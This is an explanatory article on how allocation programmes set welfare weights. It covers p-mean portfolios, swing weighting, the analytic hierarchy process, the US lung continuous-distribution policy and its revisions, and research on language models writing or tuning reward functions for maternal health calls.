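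On a graph with the low-income group's gain on one axis and the other group's gain on the other, the achievable results fill an area, and the Pareto-optimal ones lie along its outer edge. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outwards, at a slope set by the weight, until it is about to leave the area. If the edge bulges outwards, as it does when mothers within a group respond differently, the last point of contact moves along the edge as the weight changes, and every Pareto-optimal result can be reached with some weight. If the edge is straight, the line last touches the area at a corner, or along the whole edge when the slopes match. The original example has a straight edge, so it gives all or nothing, with a tie at a weight of 2.5.

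Both areas are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two achievable results stays inside the area. If an area is convex, every Pareto-optimal result maximises some weighted sum, though other results may tie with it. The area is convex when the resource divides freely and each extra unit does no more good than the one before. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) uses a single weight between 0 and 1 to index the Pareto-optimal rules for two goals, a private one such as revenue and a public one such as health.

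Yes-or-no choices can put a dent in the edge. Suppose the programme must choose one of three ready-made allocation rules:

| Rule | Extra low-income mothers engaged | Extra other mothers engaged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 12 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, but only C helps both groups. C beats A only if the weight on low-income mothers is above 3.25, and beats B only if it is below 2, so no weight selects C. Maximizing either the product of the two groups' gains or the smaller of the two gains selects C.

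This matters if the programme can't mix rules. A phone programme could follow A in three weeks out of five and B in the other two, which would engage an average of 4 more low-income mothers and 15 others, a better result than C. A health ministry choosing where to build a clinic can't alternate between districts from week to week, so a weighted sum may miss the best compromise. The same problem can arise when software picks from a fixed list, as in the system of Verma and colleagues, which uses a p-mean to choose among reward functions written by a language model.

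### Portfolios of allocation rules

A programme that adopts a p-mean still has to choose p, and few managers will have a view on whether it should be 0 or −1. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to postpone the choice. The method produces a portfolio, which is a small set of allocation rules. For every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one rule in the set achieves a guaranteed fraction of the best possible welfare, and this fraction is called the approximation factor. If the factor is 0.9, a manager who picks the right rule for their preferred p loses at most 10% of that welfare.

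The algorithm starts with a very negative p, low enough that the best rule for it also meets the guarantee for every lower value. It then searches for a higher p up to which that rule is still sure to meet the guarantee, adds the best rule for that p, and repeats until p reaches 1.

The number of rules grows at most in proportion to ln κ ÷ ln(1 ÷ approximation factor), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. This is because the best achievable welfare rises with p by at most a factor of κ over the whole range, and each new rule, except possibly the last, uses up a fixed part of that rise. If κ is 10, the bound is about 45 rules for an approximation factor of 0.9 and about 10 for a factor of 0.6. The bound doesn't depend on the number of groups, but it requires every reward to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to cases like the 100-call example, where a group may gain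 nothing.

The portfolios in the experiments were much smaller. Kim and colleagues tested them on a taxi serving four routes, disaster aid for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, and ARMMAN's calls. For ARMMAN they simulated 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with a pool of 200 rules trained on different reward functions. They compared each portfolio with rules for randomly chosen values of p and with random rules from the pool. Each score below is the lowest fraction of the best possible welfare reached at any p they checked.

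| Test and number of rules | Portfolio method | Random values of p | Random rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMMAN, 1 rule | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| ARMMAN, 2 rules | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| ARMMAN, 7 rules | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Disaster aid, 4 rules | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Taxi, 3 rules | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi, 8 rules | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The eight-rule taxi portfolio did worse than the three-rule one and fell short of its guarantee of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training, since the guarantee assumes that the software can find the best rule for each p. Building the seven-rule ARMMAN portfolio required solving for the best rule 69 times, which is quick with a ready-made pool but slow if each solution requires training a new rule. A shortcut that solved only seven times scored 0.990. All of these scores are relative to the pool, so missing a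 good allocation that none of the 200 rules produces would not lower them.

In a demonstration on the ARMMAN data, the researchers set the approximation factor at 0.60 and got three rules. They charted the total reward each rule brings to every age and education bracket, scaled so that the rule trained on the default reward scores 1.0. The three rules favour different brackets. Staff can compare the results and choose the one they prefer without agreeing on a value of p or a theory of fairness.

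The chart is useful because the welfare scores don't show these differences. Two rules with almost the same score can help different women, so a manager who wants to know whether low-income or less-educated mothers lose out has to look at the totals for each group. The scores alone give little reason to look at a second rule, since a single rule came within 8% of the best possible welfare at every p.

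## Getting the numbers from the people responsible

A manager who has decided to use a weight still has to choose its value, and in the 100-call example the difference between 2 and 3 moved every call from one group to the other. Few people can name such a number when asked directly. Decision analysts have procedures for deriving the weights from answers to easier questions.

### Swing weighting

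In swing weighting, the manager rates changes in results rather than the importance of goals. She writes down the worst and best result that each goal could realistically reach. She then imagines a programme with every goal at its worst and picks the goal she would most like to move to its best. That move, or swing, gets 100 points. She rates the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the size of that swing.

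In the 100-call example, the calls could engage 0 to 10 extra low-income mothers and 0 to 25 extra others. Suppose the manager would raise the low-income number first, gives that swing 100 points, and gives the other 80. Each extra low-income mother is then worth 100 ÷ 10 = 10 points, and each extra mother in the other group is worth 80 ÷ 25 = 3.2. The weight on low-income mothers is therefore 10 ÷ 3.2, or about 3.1, so they get all the calls.

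Suppose the analyst asks only how important the two groups are, without mentioning ranges, and the manager again answers 100 and 80. The ratio of those answers gives a weight of 1.25, and low-income mothers get no calls. An answer about importance has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much each goal could change.

### Comparing goals in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, has participants compare goals in pairs. For each pair, they say which goal matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). For example, a manager might say that low income matters twice as much as having stopped listening, that having stopped listening matters three times as much as being over 35, and that low income matters four times as much as being over 35.

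| | Low income | Stopped listening | Over 35 | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Stopped listening | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Over 35 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean of each row is the cube root of the product of its three answers. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.58, gives the weights.

Her answers are slightly inconsistent, since 2 × 3 is 6, not 4. If she had said 6, the weights would have been 60%, 30% and 10%. Saaty's consistency ratio compares the inconsistency in a set of answers with that in random answers, and he usually advises reconsidering answers with a ratio above 0.1. Hers is about 0.02. Someone who rated the first goal three times as important as the second, the second three times as important as the third, and the third three times as important as the first would have a ratio above 1 and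 equal weights on all three goals. An analyst who saw only the weights would think this person valued the goals equally.

None of these questions mentions a range, so the weights have the same problem as the manager's 100 and 80.

### Choosing between cases

Participants can also read short descriptions of two mothers and say who should get the call, then repeat this with other pairs. The analyst assumes that each mother has a hidden score, built from weights on her characteristics, and that participants are more likely to choose the mother with the higher score. In the usual logistic model, the first mother's score minus the second's equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first over the second.

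Suppose participants choose a low-income mother over an otherwise identical one 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so low income is worth ln 4 = 1.39. Suppose they also choose a mother whose response to a call is ten percentage points better 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so ten points are worth ln 1.5 = 0.41. Low income is then worth about 34 percentage points of response.

This weight has units, which helps with the problem of ranges. But the 80% could mean that everyone usually chooses the low-income mother, or that four people in five always choose her and the fifth never does. A model that pools all the answers gives the same weight in both cases.

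### The weights inside the old lung rules

American lung transplantation shows how these methods work in practice. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for organs from deceased donors. Until 2023, it sorted lung candidates into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them within each class by a score for urgency and expected survival. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for OPTN's board, illustrate the drawback with a very ill patient with a compatible blood type, 251 nautical miles from the donor, who could not move ahead of a less urgent patient with an identical blood type at 249 miles.

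The replacement, "continuous distribution", scores each candidate by adding up points, to a maximum of 100. OPTN's stated goals were fewer deaths on the waiting list, fewer flights to collect organs, smaller differences between regions, and better access for children.

OPTN first wanted to know what weights the old rules implied. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) fitted a choice model to records of how the old system had ranked candidates. In the fitted model, distance had 81% of the weight.

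The 81% figure depends on the range of distances compared. Alcorn (2020) explains in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that it comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a transplant. If priority fell evenly with distance, a range of 1,000 miles would cut the figure to about 49%. Distance would still matter most, as Alcorn says it did over less extreme ranges.

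### Asking 196 people

In the summer of 2020, OPTN invited patients, professionals and the public to weigh six attributes using the analytic hierarchy process. Of the 196 people who took part, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. The average participant spent eight minutes on 16 comparisons, about half a minute on each.

| Attribute | Implied by old rules | 2020 exercise | Launch, March 2023 | From May 2026 |
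|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.89% |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.17% |
| Has donated an organ | – | 11% | 5% | 4.72% |
| Distance from the donor | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The six groups of participants have equal influence in the 2020 column, but they disagreed. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, ranked earlier donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. The general public split the weight between urgency and survival after a transplant 36 to 64, while hospital professionals split it 56 to 44.

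Members of the same group also disagreed. When comparing urgency with survival, some patients and hospital professionals gave extreme answers in each direction, and the averages showed a moderate preference. If half of a group says 9 to 1 and the other half says 1 to 9, the average is 1 to 1, which nobody in the group believes. Alcorn reminded OPTN's lung committee that the exercise wasn't an opinion survey and that committee members should read the comments alongside the ratings.

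The question about survival referred to the first year after a transplant, and one participant commented, "My vote would be different for longer-term outcomes." The committee later switched to five-year survival, partly because of such comments. That was probably a better measure, but participants had based their weights on first-year survival.

Some findings also changed before they reached the board. In Miller and Alcorn's briefing, being hard to match is the most critical factor for participants, at approximately 40%, but it ranks fourth in Alcorn's table, at 18%.

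### From the answers to the final weights

The committee treated the exercise as a starting point and tested alternatives through the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data and simulated four sets of weights, then six more. With the weights that OPTN adopted, deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 to 260, and the share of recipients who died within two years barely changed. The median distance between donor and recipient rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles, though slightly fewer organs needed a flight.

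Doubling the weight on urgency relative to survival after a transplant would have cut waiting-list deaths further, to 231. The committee chose equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. Researchers from MIT plotted how children's access changed with the weight given to them. Access improved as the weight rose to about 20% and hardly at all beyond that, so the committee chose 20%. It cut the weight for past donors to 5% because they very rarely need a lung.

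These decisions combined a value judgement with a prediction. The public can say how much children should matter, but estimating the weight at which more points stop helping them requires a simulation. The method therefore depends on the simulation being right, and it was wrong about blood type.

### Five points that nobody could earn

Type O patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, who made up half of lung donors in 2019. Type AB patients can accept lungs from anyone. Blood type had a nominal weight of five points in the score, awarded on a steep curve according to the proportion of donors, from 0% to 100%, that a patient couldn't use. Type O patients couldn't use 50% of donors, which earned them 9.1% of the five points, or 0.455, the most any patient could get.

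*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that the committee had considered giving blood type more weight. But SRTR's simulation showed type O patients getting transplants at a higher rate under every set of weights, so extra points seemed likely to favour them unfairly.

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. In the next three months, type O patients received 276 transplants, down from 308 in the three months before, while transplants rose for every other blood type. About half of the candidates were type O, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%.

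When SRTR's staff investigated the difference, they found that their simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The extra type O transplants it predicted could not have happened. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that no real patient received mismatched lungs, because hospitals have separate safeguards against this.

According to OPTN (2023), the committee could wait four weeks for SRTR to update its simulator and report results, or use an older version that the MIT team had already corrected. It chose the older version and held a two-week public consultation instead of the usual 45 days or more. From 27 September 2023, type O patients received the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none.

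The nominal weight stayed at 5, but changing the curve had a large effect. For example, a type O patient might be expected, under the urgency formula, to survive the whole next year without a transplant. Under the original curve, an otherwise identical type A patient moved ahead of them once the type A patient's expected survival dropped below about 327 days. Under the new curve, it has to drop below about 171 days.

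Lung-only transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the first three months after the change, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*. The proportion of type O lungs going to patients with other blood types had risen from 13.7% to 32.5% at launch. OPTN (2025) reported that it was about 14.5% by the two-year review, so the correction seems to have largely reversed the increase.

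### Results to 2026

OPTN (2024) reports that in the first year, the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, and the rate at which candidates died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17. The simulation had correctly predicted that deaths would fall, but it had also predicted a fall of about 10% in the transplant rate, which instead rose by 16%.

Comparing the years before and after can't show how much of this came from the new score. The 2024 annual report by OPTN/SRTR says that the supply of donors had grown significantly, which would raise the transplant rate under any scoring system. Waiting-list deaths were also already falling. In a study reported by Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, 11.2% of patients died or left the list before OPTN widened the area for sharing lungs in 2017, compared with 8.4% after that change and 4.1% under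 the new score.

Krynychka and Hartwig (2026) reviewed the early evidence and found no loss of short-term survival after transplant. Hartwig chaired OPTN's lung committee in 2025, so the review isn't fully independent. Five-year survival made up a quarter of the original score, and nobody can measure it for patients transplanted under that score until 2028.

Some complaints concern the shape of the scales rather than the weights. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) object in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* that the urgency scale is so steep that it may favour people who are too ill for a transplant. Under the original formula, a patient expected to survive half of the next year got about 4 of the 25 urgency points. They add that OPTN's two-year report showed no clear sign of harm. At the two-year review, committee members noted that patients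 in diagnosis group B (diseases of the lungs' blood vessels) were more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant while waiting, even after reviewers had granted them extra points.

### The 2026 change to distance

In October 2025, the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that more lungs were going to patients out of the official order, and that the rise coincided with the new score. OPTN's board responded in November with an emergency measure that took effect in May 2026. The measure raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15%, cut every other weight in proportion, and replaced two distance scales with one (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2025). The board wanted to shorten journeys and have fewer hospitals near the top of each list, which should make the official order easier to follow.

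The weight rose from 10% to 15%, but the penalty for a candidate 1,000 nautical miles away, compared with one at the donor's hospital, quadrupled from 2.8 points under the old formulas to 11.25 under the new one. Anyone who saw only the two percentages would badly underestimate the change.

There was no new weighting exercise, and participants in the 2020 exercise had put distance last. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group that opposes the change, reports that lung committee members "voted unanimously not to change" the points, quoting a committee summary dated three days before the board's decision. The foundation also complains that OPTN left out clinical modelling. The measure expires after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces it following public comment.

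OPTN planned to allocate kidneys and livers the same way after lungs. Its kidney and liver committees ran similar weighting exercises, but at the end of 2025 lungs were still the only organ allocated this way.

### Food donations and kidney exchange

Two research projects asked people to choose between cases and used the answers in an allocation algorithm. Lee and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, studied which patients a kidney exchange should favour.

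Fewer than 30 donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of recipient organisations took part in *WeBuildAI*. Each chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, poverty and how recently they had received food. Software fitted a separate model to each person's choices. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, and kept whichever version they thought represented them better. For each donation, every model ranks the recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings, giving more points for higher places. Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and gave the largest share to the charity's staff. Compared with past allocations, the combined algorithm sent food to recipients in greater need without adding much travel.

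Freedman and colleagues first asked members of the public, recruited online, which characteristics would be acceptable reasons for giving a patient priority. They then had 289 people choose between fictional patients who differed in age, alcohol use and other health problems, and used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the answers into priorities for eight types of patient. This model works like the choice model above but gives each type a single score. The algorithm used the scores only to choose between plans with the same, maximum number of transplants. Such ties are common because transplants come in whole numbers. In simulations, the favoured types were more likely to get a kidney than without priorities. The exact scores hardly mattered beyond the order they produced.

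That last finding is reassuring for anyone worried about errors in the weights, but it applies only when the weights are used as tie-breakers. In the lung score, where points for blood type trade off against points for urgency, the size of each weight matters a lot.

The projects also handle disagreement differently. Freedman and colleagues combined everyone's judgments into one set of scores, so a minority that objected to penalising drinkers would only have made the penalty smaller. *WeBuildAI* keeps each person's model separate until the vote, so staff can see who would have ranked a recipient differently. But it took more of each participant's time, and its results represent a small group of people who already knew the charity.

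### Language models that infer preferences

Language models could save some of this time if they could work out people's preferences from what they write, or from facts about them. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, tested this on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They used 24 budgets from an online study, each with about 75 voters and either 10 or 20 projects. Three open language models chose projects in each of three conditions:

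- with the actual votes
- with descriptions of the votes in ordinary language
- with no votes, only the voters' age, sex and education

The score is the number of approvals the chosen projects received, divided by the number received by the projects a standard algorithm chose using the votes. Across three models and three styles of prompt, it averaged 0.67 with the votes, 0.70 with the descriptions and 0.68 with only the facts about the voters. Damle and Faltings conclude that language models can infer preferences and may do better with text than with numbers.

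The averages are also consistent with the models making poor use of the votes. In one case, a model with the full votes stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget. The votes did help in the setup that produced the best result, Qwen2.5-72B with a prompt that treated the task as an optimisation problem. It scored 0.90 with the votes, 0.79 with the descriptions and 0.82 with only the facts about voters.

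The researchers also compared the projects that the models predicted voters would support with the top 75% by actual votes. The overlap ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. If a model's list also contained three-quarters of the projects, random selection would give an overlap of about 0.75, so these figures are weak evidence that the models could predict what voters wanted.

The descriptions are a limited test as well. GPT-4o wrote them from the votes, so each contained a clear preference that the other models could identify. Real comments are messier. In the lung exercise, for example, the participant who mentioned longer-term outcomes was pointing out that the question used the wrong measure, more than expressing a preference between the two options.

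Guessing preferences from age, sex and education carries another risk for an organisation like ARMMAN. A model might predict fairly well what low-income mothers in general would want from the calls but be wrong about the women in its programme, who would have had no chance to correct it.

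## Having a language model write the reward function

Once an organisation has decided whom to favour and by how much, someone has to turn that decision into a function the software can run, and rewrite it whenever the priorities change. Since 2023, researchers have been using language models to do this. The reward function for a restless bandit can be a single line of code, so a model can produce a plausible one in seconds, but finding out how it changes who gets called takes much longer.

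Later work builds on two papers from 2023. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon et al.) describes the desired behaviour in a prompt and uses the language model's judgement of what a system did as the reward. *Eureka* (Ma et al.) has GPT-4 write the reward function as code instead. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes how Eureka works. The model reads the simulator's source code and writes a batch of reward functions. Software trains a simulated robot on each one, and the model receives a summary of the training results and tries to improve the best function. On most tasks, the resulting reward functions beat those written by human experts.

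Eureka wasn't suited to allocation without changes. Someone has to define in advance how to score each trained robot, such as by how fast it runs. In allocation that score would be F, which nobody has written down. The robots also don't compete with each other, whereas in a phone programme, giving one woman extra points can mean that another doesn't get a call. Behari and colleagues designed the Decision-Language Model (DLM) for this situation.

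### How the Decision-Language Model works

A member of staff types one sentence, and the software does the rest:

1. It builds a prompt from three parts: the request, a list of the mothers' recorded characteristics, and instructions for writing the code.
2. The language model writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of Python.
3. For each candidate, the software trains an allocation rule in a simulation. A neural network learns when a call to a mother is worth a given charge, and a second network adjusts the charge to keep the calls within the budget. The charge does the same job as the bonus in the definition of the Whittle index.
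4. The software runs each trained rule and prints a table showing what percentage of all engaged weeks came from each band of age, income and education, and from each language, call time, type of phone owner and registering organisation.
5. The language model reads the request and both tables, and names the better candidate. That function goes into the next prompt as an example, and the model writes two more.

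The model never sees a score. It has only the tables to go on in the fifth step, which is the reflection step.

The coding instructions require the model to write a reward that is always positive and rises when a mother becomes engaged. They also include a worked example in which the request is to favour people who are older and rich, and the answer uses the same 0.1 and 2 points as the reference rewards. The model could therefore match the reference weights just by copying these numbers, though it often chose other numbers in the functions that Behari and colleagues print.

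### The 2024 results

The simulation used seven weeks of listening records from 7,668 mothers. For each of the 16 requests, Behari and colleagues did 200 runs, each with a fresh sample of 48 mothers. The language model was Gemini Pro, an early model in Google's Gemini series, and it had two rounds with two candidates in each. On the researchers' scale, where the reference reward scores 1, the method averaged 0.93 with reflection and 0.87 without it, compared with the default reward's 0.57. (The appendix table gives 0.92 and 0.85 for the first two.)

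Reflection raised the score on 11 requests and lowered it on four. The gain was statistically significant on eight. The largest gain, from 0.67 to 0.90, was on a request to favour women who were registered with an NGO and preferred evening calls. On a request to favour both the youngest and the oldest, reflection lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.92.

Some of the benefit may come from having four candidates to choose from, rather than from revising earlier ones. The experiment doesn't separate the two. The researchers repeated the test with the model asked to reason step by step before answering, and found no significant improvement. The 16 scores from that version average 0.85 with reflection and 0.83 without, so most of the gain from reflection disappeared.

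Each score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, so with 200 runs per request, the 50 worst don't affect the score. This is a sensible way to compare methods when a few extreme runs would distort the average. But a programme would probably run the method once per request, and its staff would want to know how bad those 50 runs were.

Gemini Pro has long been out of date, so these figures mainly reflect what was possible in 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes identifying the characteristics named in a request, but it would have no better way to determine what ARMMAN's staff mean by "slightly".

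### A weight of 1.2 instead of 21

The request about older mothers reads "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution". In the functions below, s is 1 for an engaged mother and 0 otherwise, and "oldest" is 1 for a mother aged 51 to 60.

| Version | Example function | Points for an engaged woman in the oldest group, relative to any other | Average score on this request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | s | 1 to 1 | 0.41 |
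| Model, before reflection | 0.6s + 0.4s × oldest | 1.7 to 1 | 0.91 |
| Model, after reflection | s + 0.2s × oldest | 1.2 to 1 | 0.99 |
| Reference reward | 0.1s + 2s × oldest | 21 to 1 | 1.00 |

After reflection, the example's weight is further from the reference, but the score is higher. Behari and colleagues don't explain why, so the explanations here are inferences.

One is that each function comes from a single run, while each score averages many runs in which the model may have written a different function. So 0.99 is not the score of the function with the 1.2-to-1 weight. In another run on the same request, printed in the appendix, the model compared a function that favoured all women over 30 by 2.3 to 1 with one that favoured women over 40 by 21 to 1, and chose the second.

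The other is that a weight matters only when it changes who gets a call. Suppose there are two calls a week and five mothers, with these invented Whittle indices under the default reward:

| | Index at weight 1 | At weight 1.2 | At weight 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger mother 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Younger mother 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Younger mother 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Older mother 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 9.45 |
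| Older mother 2 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 9.03 |

Under the default reward, both calls go to younger mothers. With a weight of 1.2, both go to older mothers. A weight of 21 produces the same allocation, so it gets the same score. A weight of 1.2 is enough only because the five women are closely matched. With mothers A and B, it would not change the allocation.

A second run in the appendix supports this explanation. The request was to favour middle-aged Marathi speakers. One candidate made an engaged woman in the favoured group worth 36 times as much as any other, and the other made her worth twice as much. Despite this 18-fold difference in relative weight, the share of engaged weeks that went to women aged 31 to 40 was nearly the same, at 82.8% under the first and 81.9% under the second.

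The scores are therefore better evidence that the model can identify the right women than that it can choose the right weight. With only 48 mothers, a wide range of weights can lead to the same calls. A real programme has thousands of women, and some will always be close to the cut-off, so almost any change in the weight will change some of the calls. A weight of 1.2 arguably fits the word "slightly" better than 21, but the scores can't reflect that.

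### When the request is unclear

One request asked the model to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" that might put a woman at risk, and to give such women slight preference. The reference reward takes this to mean women whose phone belongs to their husband or family. In the run that Behari and colleagues print in full, the model wrote two functions that both miss this meaning:

- The first gave extra points to women aged 31 to 50 if the phone belonged to a husband or relative.
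- The second gave one point to any engaged woman, plus 5 if she was aged 10 to 20, 4 if she was 21 to 30, 3 if she spoke Gujarati, and 2 if the phone belonged to her family. A husband's phone earned nothing.

The model chose the second function. Behari and colleagues treat this as a failure of reflection and say that such requests may need more input from people. The function does look wrong, since it gives a woman's youth more than twice the weight of a family phone. But the model had to choose from the tables, which were almost identical. Women whose phone belonged to a husband or relative had 65.3% of the engaged weeks under the first function and 66.2% under the second, so even someone who knew the intended meaning might have picked the second.

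The tables also couldn't have revealed one of the faults, the three extra points for speaking Gujarati. Gujarati speakers had none of the engaged weeks under either function, so the extra points had no visible effect. If the programme used the function in a district with many Gujarati speakers, they could shift many calls to those speakers, although nobody had asked for this. A person reading the code would see the problem immediately, which is a good reason to have the model write code and a person read it.

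Across all the runs on this request, the method still averaged 0.92 after reflection, although only 6% of the characteristics in the model's functions were ones that the reference reward uses. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have found substitutes that correlate with phone ownership. The 6% may also understate how many of the model's choices were relevant. On a much clearer request, to favour women who don't own their phone, the score was 0.97 but the corresponding figure was just 11%. A function can correctly select these women with the condition "not owned by the woman", but that condition would count as a miss if the reference reward uses ownership by husbands and families instead.

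### A proof about finding the weights

Behari and colleagues also prove a result about whether a language model could find good weights by this process. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of characteristics, that no weight is negative and only a few are above zero, and that the characteristics with positive weights are already known. The model then searches for each weight among the powers of some base α, from α^(−K) to α^K. They found that in practice the model often used a base of 10, which gives values such as 0.1, 1 and 10.

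A final assumption, monotonicity, concerns V, the value the model gives to the table of outcomes that a set of weights produces. If one set of weights is at least as close to the true weights as another on every characteristic, its V must be at least as high.

Given all this, the proposition is that some transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) can find the weights with the highest V. It starts with every weight at its lowest value, raises the first one step by step until V stops improving, and then moves on to the next. The number of tables it evaluates grows in proportion to K times the number of non-zero weights. With three characteristics and seven possible values for each, it evaluates about 21 tables, while trying every combination would take 343.

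This proves that such a network exists, but not that Gemini Pro is one or that it follows this procedure. The monotonicity assumption is also doubtful for allocation, because only the relative sizes of the rewards affect who gets a call. Suppose the true reward is 1 point for an engaged mother and 2 extra points if she has a low income. Weights of 2 and 4 would produce the right calls. Weights of 2 and 3 are each at least as close to the true values, but they favour low-income mothers too little. A model that evaluated the outcomes perfectly would rank 2 and 4 higher wherever the calls differed, which violates the assumption.

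Even when the assumption holds, the answer can only be as precise as the list of permitted values allows. For the reference reward with 0.1 and 2, the nearest powers of 10 are 0.1 and 1, which would lower the relative weight from 21 to 11.

### Fine-tuning a smaller model

A non-profit may not want to depend on a commercial model like Gemini, because its data are sensitive and it is limited in what it can send to an outside company. It could run an open model on its own computers, but these models tend to be smaller, and reflection works less well with a weaker model. Reflection also takes time because it requires repeated rounds of simulation. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small open model to write a good reward function on the first attempt.

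They began with 190 requests similar to those in the 2024 study. GPT-4o mini wrote 20 reward functions for each request, and the researchers simulated how each function would distribute 210 calls a week among 2,100 mothers. They then drew 50 pairs of functions per request and asked GPT-4o mini ten times per pair which function suited the request better. This produced 9,500 pairs with vote counts. The example in the workshop version of the paper, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), gives the judge each group's total rather than its percentage, so a group can't appear to gain just because another group lost.

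Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model on such pairs, makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to a starting version of the model. However, the model can also learn the judge's mistakes. Kim and colleagues expected many mistakes, because the judge had to work out from tables of outcomes which of two functions better matched a vague sentence. Their method, DPO-PRO, gives less weight to close votes.

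For a single pair, let q be the fraction of votes for the first function. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary DPO loss if the first function is the better one, and ℓ₂ the loss if the second is. Ordinary DPO minimises qℓ₁ + (1 − q)ℓ₂. DPO-PRO replaces q with the worst plausible value p, and minimises

max over p of pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₂, where (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q) and p is between 0 and 1

The number ρ sets how far p can be from q. If ρ is 0.1, p has to equal q after a 10-to-0 vote, so nothing changes. After a 9-to-1 vote, p can be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.99, and after a 5-to-5 vote, from 0.34 to 0.66. The worst p is always the one least favorable to the option the model currently rates higher, so the model is penalized for being confident about a pair on which the judge was divided. The worst p has a simple formula, so finding it adds almost no computation to training.

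### How the small model compares

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini, an open model with fewer than four billion parameters. They compared it with the 2024 reflection method, which they reran with the newer Gemini 2.0 in place of the original Gemini Pro. In some tests they added noise by mixing in the opposite preference at a rate of 30%, which turns a 9-to-1 vote into roughly 2 to 1.

| Method | Reference reward, no added noise | Reference reward, added noise | Win rate, no added noise | Win rate, added noise |
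|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection with Gemini 2.0 | 6,073 | – | 24.8% | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

The first two columns of results give each method's average total under the reference rewards. The win rate is how often GPT-4o mini chose the method's allocation over the one produced by the preferred function in the researchers' data.

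DPO-PRO did better than ordinary DPO on the reference rewards at every setting of ρ, but its win rate was sometimes lower at settings not shown here. DPO-PRO did worse than reflection on both measures, although the abstract calls the two comparable. On the reference rewards, the gap at ρ = 0.3 is 3% to 5%. It is hard to say whether that is small, because the results don't include the default reward or random calling, which would help show how much of the 6,000 points any method would have earned anyway. Every method lost most of its comparisons with the preferred functions in the data, but GPT-4o mini had chosen those functions, so it was likely to choose them again.

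Adding noise raised every fine-tuned model's score on the reference rewards, when it should have lowered them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the votes were already unreliable and that the extra noise kept the models from learning accidental patterns. The workshop paper used a larger open model, Llama 3 8B, with ρ = 0.1. Adding noise there lowered ordinary DPO's win rate from 55.0% to 45.0% and raised DPO-PRO's from 35.3% to 63.9%. With Phi-3 Mini at the same ρ, noise lowered DPO-PRO's win rate. The tables give no margins of error, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. The evidence that the robust loss helps with this task is therefore fairly weak.

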